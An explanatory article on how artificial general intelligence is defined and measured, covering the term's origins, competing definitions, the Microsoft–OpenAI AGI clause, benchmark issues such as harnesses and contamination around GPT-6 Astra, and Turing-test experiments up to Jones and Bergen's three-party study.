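# Defining and Measuring Artificial General Intelligence

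## What the term AGI means and what it takes to measure it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities comparable to a human's. No more exact definition is generally accepted. The definitions in use differ on how many kinds of tasks the system must handle, how well it must handle them, and which people it must match.

This disagreement became public after OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether the model qualified. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote the following Monday that "AGI has arrived". The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on puzzles, had found that Astra needed fewer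 moves than a typical human player on 96% of the levels in its newest test. Yet ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he expected people would soon find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. They were all discussing the same model, but they differed over what AGI means and what would count as evidence of it.

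### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud was warning about molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which tiny machines copy themselves and then assemble products from the molecules up. Gubrud feared that rival powers with such factories could multiply their arsenals within days, and that each would feel pressed to strike first. In Gubrud's view, advanced AI made the danger worse because it could run the whole process without people.

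Gubrud defined an AGI as a system that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The system could imitate the brain but did not have to. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military". The omission makes the definition look more like a general theory of machine intelligence than it was.

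The term entered AI research separately, through a book Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing on ways to build AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought its working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and is now at Google DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, Legg among them, date the suggestion to 2001; Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, remembers it as "2002 or so". Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) published the book as *Artificial general intelligence*, and in its preface they "christen" a body of work that, they write, had never had a name.

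Goertzel objected to the obvious alternative, "strong AI", partly because it implied that a program like Deep Blue was "weak AI", which seemed needlessly rude to the builders of such a strong chess program. He also objected because philosophers already used the phrase for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general mental ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

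The editors wanted to distinguish AGI from "narrow AI", a term that Goertzel (2007) traced to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel apply it to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. They thought that nearly the whole field had settled for such programs, although its original goal had been general intelligence. The mood of the 1990s partly explains their defensiveness. Goertzel, quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

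Pennachin and Goertzel also doubted the assumption, behind much work on narrow AI, that solving separate subproblems adds up over time to solving the whole. They argued that the best way to build one mental ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of an integrated mind. The General Problem Solver, an early system that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, also fell short of general intelligence. It could solve puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, but it learned nothing from solving them. Pennachin and Goertzel's list of what an AGI should have therefore emphasizes learning. The system should solve problems without restriction to one domain, in the sense that a human can; it should learn from its surroundings and from teachers; and it should get better at new types of problem as it meets more of them. The list doesn't specify how much of each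 ability is enough, and in a later introduction to the field, Wang and Goertzel treat the precise definition of AGI as one of the questions the field itself has to work out.

### Generality and level of performance

Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, which is separate from how well it does any one of them. Musser illustrates the difference by comparing a pocket calculator with an early large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. The early language model was barely articulate, but it could attempt almost any request that can be put into words. The calculator would rank above the language model on a test made up only of long division, but below it on a test that counted how many kinds of request a system can attempt.

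In everyday use, people have come to confuse the two dimensions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a system well above the human level. He emphasizes breadth instead, and so holds that AGI arrived with the first systems that mastered language. Someone who insists on a high level of performance in every area can deny that the same systems are AGI, and no new experiment would settle the disagreement.

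Neither generality nor level has a natural stopping point. Goertzel concedes that "general" is an awkward word, because every real system is better at some kinds of problem than others. Pennachin and Goertzel note, for example, that most humans estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Goertzel also calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on a longer scale. It is the usual reference mainly because humans are the only example of broad intelligence anyone can test.

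### The parts of a claim

OpenAI has at times described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded in Information Age by asking "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Johnson also asked about the conditions and the tools the system may use. OpenAI's description specifies none of these. Checking a claim of AGI requires a definition, a set of tasks, a group of people for comparison, a rule that turns performance into a score, a threshold, and someone to judge the result.

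ARC Prize's work on Astra supplies nearly all of these, but deliberately leaves out a threshold for AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its tasks are the small turn-based games of ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal themselves. The foundation runs the tests, scores players partly on how many actions they need, and compares models with about 500 members of the public. When it launched the games, ARC Prize said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that their fixed rules and closed goals do not represent the complexity of the real world.

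Company leaders' statements about AGI omit different things. Under OpenAI's charter, the term means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent industry critic, complained that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Who judges whether AGI has been reached also matters, since Walsh observes that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Burnell and colleagues would have an independent third party audit both the tasks and the results.

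The sections below cover the competing definitions, then the tests with their human comparisons and scoring rules, and finally the verdicts.

### Basic concepts of measurement

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The rule must settle which run counts as well as which answers are right, because a generative model can do well on a task in one run and badly in the next. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft of OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the published version 99.9%. Both figures appear in ARC Prize's results, for different settings of how much reasoning the model does before it acts. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, connected shifts of this kind in OpenAI's figures with "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a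 test under slightly altered conditions to get the highest score. A best score shows what a system can do under favourable conditions, but a user who runs it once may get a worse result.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. For each level of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. A system that beats this baseline uses fewer actions than the typical successful player, which is a harder standard than the typical player overall. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that at least two people solved each task, out of the two to ten who tried it. This shows that untrained people can solve each puzzle, but not how many an average person would solve. Burnell and colleagues propose a broader group, a demographically representative sample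 of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the machine.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. If a public web page contains a puzzle and its solution, and a company trains its model on that page, the model may reproduce the solution without working anything out. Burnell and colleagues regard contamination as a widespread problem, because many of the best existing benchmarks are fully public. To prevent it, testers can use a held-out test, whose items they keep private. ARC Prize announces record scores only on task sets that it does not publish. This protection is limited, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the items to the company that runs it.

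Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. If an arithmetic test consists of long word problems, a pupil who calculates well but reads badly will score low, and a teacher who treats the score as a measure of arithmetic will misjudge that pupil. Contamination inflates scores instead, by turning a test of reasoning into a test of memory. A benchmark can also measure a narrower ability than its name suggests. Walsh thinks ARC-AGI-3 captures fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, but leaves out many other aspects of AGI. On the day of the launch, Marcus (2026) made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling success on the ARC-AGI tests impressive but, despite their name, no proof of AGI.

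A harness is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, the "Provider Adapter", preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. At "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. Its best result in the standard harness, at maximum effort, was 62.7%. OpenAI had described the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

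Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces one such comparison that spread widely after the launch, including through TNW's own coverage. It set Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, achieved with the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. There is also a question of principle about which score to credit to the model. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with the help of its harness to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, including built-in tools, because people use the whole system and outsiders often cannot separate its components. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, though it expects a future AGI to need only the standard harness.

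Jaggedness is the uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses found in AI systems. Live Science reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of multistep office workflows. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than its predecessor at customer support and at reasoning over long documents. Percentages from different benchmarks do not share a scale, and 41.4% could be above or below what an office worker would score. Human baselines solve this problem, and Burnell and colleagues would use them to express each result as the share of the human sample that the system outperforms. They would also report different abilities separately. A system that outperformed 99% of people at reasoning and 10% at learning would have an average just above the human median,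 but would be a poor choice for any job that has to be learned along the way.

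## Competing definitions and the verdicts they give

How much a weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system with serious gaps in its abilities can still qualify if an AGI only has to match people at most tasks, but a single gap rules it out if it has to match them at every task. Many definitions don't specify which standard applies.

### The choices a definition makes

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, compares nine definitions before proposing its own scheme. The nine differ on which tasks count. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel meant the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig considered the leading language models of 2023 to be AGIs already because of the range of topics, languages and tasks they could handle. OpenAI counts only economically valuable work.

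The choice of comparison group can reverse a verdict even when everyone agrees on the tasks. Suppose that one adult in twenty can program. A system that programs better than 95% of all adults may then be worse than every programmer. It would easily beat the median adult but look like a beginner next to the median programmer. Some definitions, including one based on psychological theories of human ability, compare the system with a well-educated adult, while others compare it with experts in each field. The strictest comparison is with all of humanity, which a system passes only if nobody alive does better.

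Definitions also set different thresholds. Brookings' *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence* compares several and notes that OpenAI's requires an AGI to outperform humans, while the others require only comparable performance. Forrester complains in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a response to the claims about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, that several of the ten requirements for AGI that Gary Marcus has named in a bet "look more like superintelligence than AGI".

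Autonomy is separate from skill. A model that answers every question well may still be unable to run a project for a week without someone telling it what to do next. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a high degree of autonomy, but Morris and colleagues leave it out, reasoning that people might build an AGI and choose to keep it under close control.

Morris and colleagues also leave out physical work. They think the ability to do it makes a system more general, but that a system without it can still be an AGI. Marcus implicitly disagrees, since one of the five test tasks that accompany his definition is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" seems to cover plumbing and nursing. Morris and colleagues doubt that the company meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence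 of what OpenAI meant in 2018, and including physical work would greatly increase how much an AGI would have to do.

Some definitions require an AGI to keep learning after its release. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, describes AGI as AI that is not specialised but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A system released with a thousand skills but unable to learn more would fail this test, however good those skills were. Morris and colleagues also consider learning essential, since no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use.

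Definitions of AGI rarely include cost, but it matters in forecasts about work. Few firms would pay ten times an accountant's salary for a machine that can do an accountant's job.

### Economic and cognitive definitions

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues credit this definition with focusing on what a system can do rather than how it works, and with offering economic value as a possible measure. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. They may contribute indirectly to economic value, through the sales of a novel or the success of a chief executive, but it is unclear whether this captures all of them.

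Morris and colleagues also object that a system creates economic value only once people use it. If a law forbade a machine to practise medicine, for example, the machine would earn nothing as a doctor, however well it could diagnose. They would judge a system by what it can do, so that legal and social obstacles don't affect the verdict. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds the opposite case, in which a machine replaces workers because it is cheap and works on a huge scale, without matching their thinking. Still, as Aguilera Briones grants, much of the reason anyone cares whether AGI has arrived is its effect on work, which is a strong point in favour of the economic definition.

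OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", which drops the charter's autonomy requirement and economic criterion. A system that answered questions brilliantly but could not work alone might meet this definition and fail the charter's. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on present problems than the charter did.

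Forecasters often use an economic criterion too, because they need an observable event to forecast. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is far more demanding than the charter's, because it covers "every task" rather than "most" work and requires machines to be cheaper as well. The median forecast for it is 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The same surveys ask about the full automation of labour, which the experts do not give a 50% chance until 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. It suggests that the wording of the question affected the answers more than the experts' views about technology did. The figures also predate the models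 of 2026, so they are a better guide to the effect of definitions than to the date of AGI.

Cognitive definitions leave money out. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, favours a strict version, in which an AGI should be able to do any cognitive task that humans can. Because of the word "any", a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of AGI. Toby Walsh's remark about Astra and eight-year-olds is an argument of this kind. However, the standard doesn't specify which humans' abilities count. If it covers every task that some human can do, no individual human meets it, because nobody has every human skill. It is much easier to meet if it covers only what nearly all humans can do, but it then excludes expert work.

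### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues place systems on a grid with two dimensions, performance and generality, instead of setting a single threshold. They compare their scheme to the levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss progress in self-driving cars without first agreeing on when a car counts as self-driving. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask for help. The grid below shows where they placed systems in 2023.

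| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
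| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

The fourth level was originally "Virtuoso", and Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* still uses that name.

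A general system gets the rating it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of 2023 Competent at short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. They therefore placed these chatbots at Level 1 and called ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI". The name can mislead, because the level that best fits most earlier definitions of AGI is the next one up, Competent AGI.

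The word "skilled" makes the levels above Level 1 harder to reach than they look, because a system is compared only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The programming example above shows how much this matters. Morris and colleagues do not always follow this rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, but most people are not skilled illustrators. Three years later Burnell and colleagues, who describe the Levels as a first step toward their own framework, chose the broader sample of adults described in the previous section. A system could rate higher or lower in one Google DeepMind scheme than in the other solely because the comparison groups differ.

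DALL-E 2 also shows the gap between what a system can do and what its users get. Morris and colleagues rated its potential as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best images. Some skilled users were selling prompts to others.

The grid can classify definitions as well as systems. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition fits Emerging AGI, and those of Legg and Shanahan fit Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent. That match depends on the charter's phrase "outperform humans", which can be read two ways. If the humans are the typical workers in each occupation, a system just above the 50th percentile outperforms them, and the charter's definition is closer to Competent AGI. If the system has to outperform nearly all of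 them, the 99th percentile is about right.

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0 to 5. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI serves respectively as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work while people guide it, and a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but designers don't have to use those levels. For example, a school might prefer to have no AI in an exam, however good the available models are.

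Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark for placing new models on the grid. They left open which tasks should make up the general column, and whether a system must always pass some of them, such as learning a new skill. They also didn't set the share of tasks a system has to pass, though they expected it to be "a very high percentage", probably below 100. They wanted testers to keep adding tasks, because no list could cover everything that a general system might do. Showing that a system falls short of a level is easier, since it takes only some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The placements in the table are therefore informed estimates by researchers, several of whom worked for a company whose chatbots were among the systems they rated.

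### A definition with money attached

Most disputes about the meaning of AGI have no direct consequences, but for several years one definition affected Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft would lose those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI.

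The contract from that year became public as an exhibit in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it used the charter's definition, changed only from the plural to the singular. The contract therefore kept all the ambiguities of a definition written to describe a mission. Aguilera Briones infers from press reports and the companies' later disclosures that OpenAI at first had the right to decide whether it had achieved AGI, although it had an obvious interest in the answer.

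A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. In December 2024 The Information described documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to wording close to the charter's. On that reading, a system had to pass both an ability test and a profit test. A lucrative but narrow product would not count as AGI, and neither would a very capable system that could not generate enough profit. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the profit test protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI.

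The number was easier to check than the charter's phrase. But the passage refers to the ability to generate profits, and people can disagree about a system's future earnings almost as much as about its intelligence.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. OpenAI (2025) listed what depended on the outcome:

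- Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud had exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to software developers, until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- The agreement to share revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever happened, and would now include models developed after AGI.

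The last of these removed much of the original danger for Microsoft, which no longer risked losing the products themselves. Microsoft still had reasons to prefer a late verdict, and OpenAI an early one, so an outside panel made sense. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or state what test they would apply. A joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison also quotes, said only that the contractual definition and the process for applying it remained the same.

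A contract of this kind needs a date on which rights transfer, but Altman had already questioned whether AGI would arrive on a specific date. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American, he said he had stopped thinking of AGI as "a moment in time", and added that people would probably not even agree on the year.

The current terms date from 27 April 2026. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms.

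Willison concludes from the words about technology progress that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the public documents do not explain the change or show whether the panel still has any function. Microsoft's announcement does not mention AGI. Either way, the main payments and the licence now have fixed dates. Greg Brockman's statement in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached AGI did not change any of the published terms.

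### An audit of the definitions

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, uses the history of the clause, among other cases, to argue that definitions of AGI need auditing. The work belongs to design science, a tradition in which research produces tools for solving problems. The tool here is a procedure for checking whether a definition could support a public verdict, meaning that competent people with no stake in the matter could apply the definition to a system and reach the same answer.

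The procedure scores each definition as high, partial or low on five criteria. The first is whether the definition comes with a repeatable test that a system can fail. The second is generality. To score high, a definition must require either breadth across different areas that its users cannot adjust after seeing the results, or success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system. The third is whether the definition makes the role of autonomy clear. A definition can score high whether it requires autonomy or explicitly does not, and it loses marks only if it leaves that role unstated. The fourth is how precisely the definition specifies the people, or other standard, that a system must match. The fifth is stability, meaning that old results should still make sense after someone revises the test.

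A sixth criterion, which is not scored, records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. Aguilera Briones keeps these facts separate from the scores, since a definition isn't false merely because its author profits from it.

Aguilera Briones groups definitions by what they count as an achievement and scores one example of each. The results are as follows.

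| Family and example | Repeatable test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: better than humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Capability levels: Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric: parity with a well-educated adult | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
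| Skill-acquisition efficiency: the ARC-AGI tests | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Deflationary: no single definition is possible or desirable | Low | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined | Not defined |

The charter gets only a partial score for autonomy because it includes the phrase "highly autonomous" but doesn't explain how to verify it. The Levels score high on autonomy because they grade it on its own scale, but they lose marks for having no finished test. The psychometric family, which adapts human ability tests to machines, takes its list of abilities from an existing theory, so nobody can drop an inconvenient one after seeing the results. The ARC-AGI tests do equally well by giving systems puzzles they have not seen before. No family scores high on stability. For example, ARC Prize openly replaced its first set of puzzles with a harder one and gave its reasons, but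 scores on the two sets are not comparable.

Some of these marks are debatable. The performance family comes last, but Aguilera Briones acknowledges assembling its definition from common phrases. Those phrases are vague, which lowers the score, and a more careful advocate could raise it by specifying the tasks and the people. The high mark for ARC-AGI's comparison standard looks generous, because the human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 provides little information about how an ordinary person would perform.

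Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the scores, and acknowledges that other raters might disagree. The table is also specific to one purpose. Someone who wanted a definition for forecasting would care more about measurable trends, and someone who wanted an early warning of danger would accept false alarms that would be unacceptable in a public verdict.

Aguilera Briones applied the families of definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold under the performance family if the tasks are broad enough. It fails under the psychometric family, which requires matching an educated adult across the whole range of abilities, because the systems tested in 2025 had severe weaknesses in long-term memory. The systems of 2023 rank as Emerging under the Levels, and judging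 the claim under the economic family would require evidence about jobs. The claim is also unsupported under the ARC-AGI family, because the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private puzzles.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that last piece of evidence out of date, but the main finding does not depend on it. "Better than an educated adult at many tasks" and "equal to an educated adult in every ability" sound alike, so a claim can seem to meet the second, stricter standard when it meets only the first.

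From the sixth criterion, Aguilera Briones concludes that governments need enough expertise to question and refuse definitions of AGI written elsewhere. Microsoft and OpenAI twice changed who could certify AGI, and what followed from certification, within seven years. They could do so because both were parties to the contract. A country that wrote a company's definition into its own laws would have no comparable say in changing that definition. The author discloses a professional interest in this conclusion, which continues the author's earlier work on national control of algorithms.

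### One system under five definitions

A hypothetical system shows how much the verdict can depend on single words in a definition. Suppose a company releases an AI system with no robot body. Testers give it 100 cognitive tasks. It can attempt all of them, and on 85 it equals or beats the median adult who has the relevant skill. The 15 failures include every task that takes several days of practice, because the system forgets what it has learned when an assignment ends. It can do a full day's work without supervision. Desk work earns 60% of all wages in this economy, and the system outperforms human workers at 70% of that desk work, measured by wages. Competition keeps prices close to running costs, so the system can earn early investors at most $20 billion.

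The system is an AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard. They look for breadth, and it can attempt everything on the list. They set no minimum level of performance, so its 15 failures don't count against it.

If an AGI must be able to do any cognitive task, the same failures mean the system is not an AGI. If "any" were replaced with "most", the system would qualify. It might also qualify if it were compared with a different group of people, provided most adults would also fail the 15 tasks.

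Passing 85 of 100 tasks would seem to make the system a Competent AGI on the Levels grid, but it cannot learn a new skill and keep it. Morris and colleagues call such learning a prerequisite for generality, yet leave open whether a system must always pass the tasks that test it. A grader who only counts passed tasks would therefore rate the system Competent AGI, while one who also requires it to pass the learning tasks would rate it Emerging AGI, the same level as the chatbots of 2023.

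The charter's verdict depends on whether physical work counts. Desk work accounts for 60% of wages, and the system outperforms people at 70% of that share, or 42% of the total. If physical work counts, the system is not an AGI, because 42% is less than "most economically valuable work". If only desk work counts, the figure is 70% and the system is an AGI, provided that working for a day without supervision counts as "highly autonomous".

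The system would still fail under the reported 2023 contract, because $20 billion is far short of $100 billion. The same system might pass without having learned to do anything new if the company's competitors went out of business and the company could raise its prices.

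## Tests by conversation, examination and employment

Disputes over undefined words are older than the term AGI. In *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He considered studying how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", but that would amount to an opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about the outcome of a game.

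### The imitation game

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, so if asked about his hair he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help, but insisting that she is the woman does little good, because the man can type the same sentence. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play.

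This scoring rule includes a human baseline. If interrogators choose wrongly in 30% of the games between a man and a woman, a machine has to fool them in 30% of its games. Most later experimenters have instead used 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Turing also did not make clear whether the machine should imitate a woman or a human being in general.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast about the machines of around 2000, not the standard for passing. The organisers of a 2014 contest in London nevertheless treated it as the standard, and announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed because 33% of the judges thought it was human. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason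 to forgive its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge.

Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant anyone to run the game. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, considers it a philosophical device for answering objections to machine intelligence and says later readers mistook it for an actual test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, treat it as a real criterion and say nobody has followed the instructions properly. On either view, Turing offered success as sufficient evidence of intelligence but not as a requirement, since an intelligent machine might be bad at pretending to be human.

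### The Loebner Prize

The businessman Hugh Loebner sponsored an annual contest based on the game, first held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who was a referee that year, wrote in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the organisers knew no program could pass if the judges could ask anything. They therefore limited each participant, human or machine, to a single topic announced in advance, and required the judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Faulty equipment reduced the number of human participants from four to two, and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven.

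Joseph Weintraub's program won with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges thought it was human. It often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns switched, as Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA had done in the 1960s. When this produced nonsense, the reply could pass for whimsy. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how to unmask the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, which the rules did not allow. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human participant whose topic was Shakespeare, for a computer. At least one thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

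Shieber objected that conversation was a plausible test of intelligence only because it could turn to any subject. He also argued that holding the contest every year left entrants too little time to develop a fundamentally new approach. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded annually to whoever got highest off the ground. The first winner puts big springs on his shoes, and the next entrants build bigger springs because a year is too short to invent the wing.

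The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995. The contest last ran in 2019, and no program ever won the larger prizes of $25,000 and $100,000 for passing more demanding versions of the test.

### Language models in the three-party game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, first reported in 2025 that language models had passed a test close to Turing's. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes 1,023 games with 284 participants, of whom 126 were undergraduates and 158 were paid volunteers from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with the human witness and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose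 which one was human.

Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them information about the game and recent news. In some games they also used a "persona" prompt, which instructed the models to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had picked this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system over the real person.

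| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A system passed if interrogators did no better than chance at picking out the human. Both models with the persona met this standard in both groups. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators, because if they had been guessing, they would have picked it as the human about half the time.

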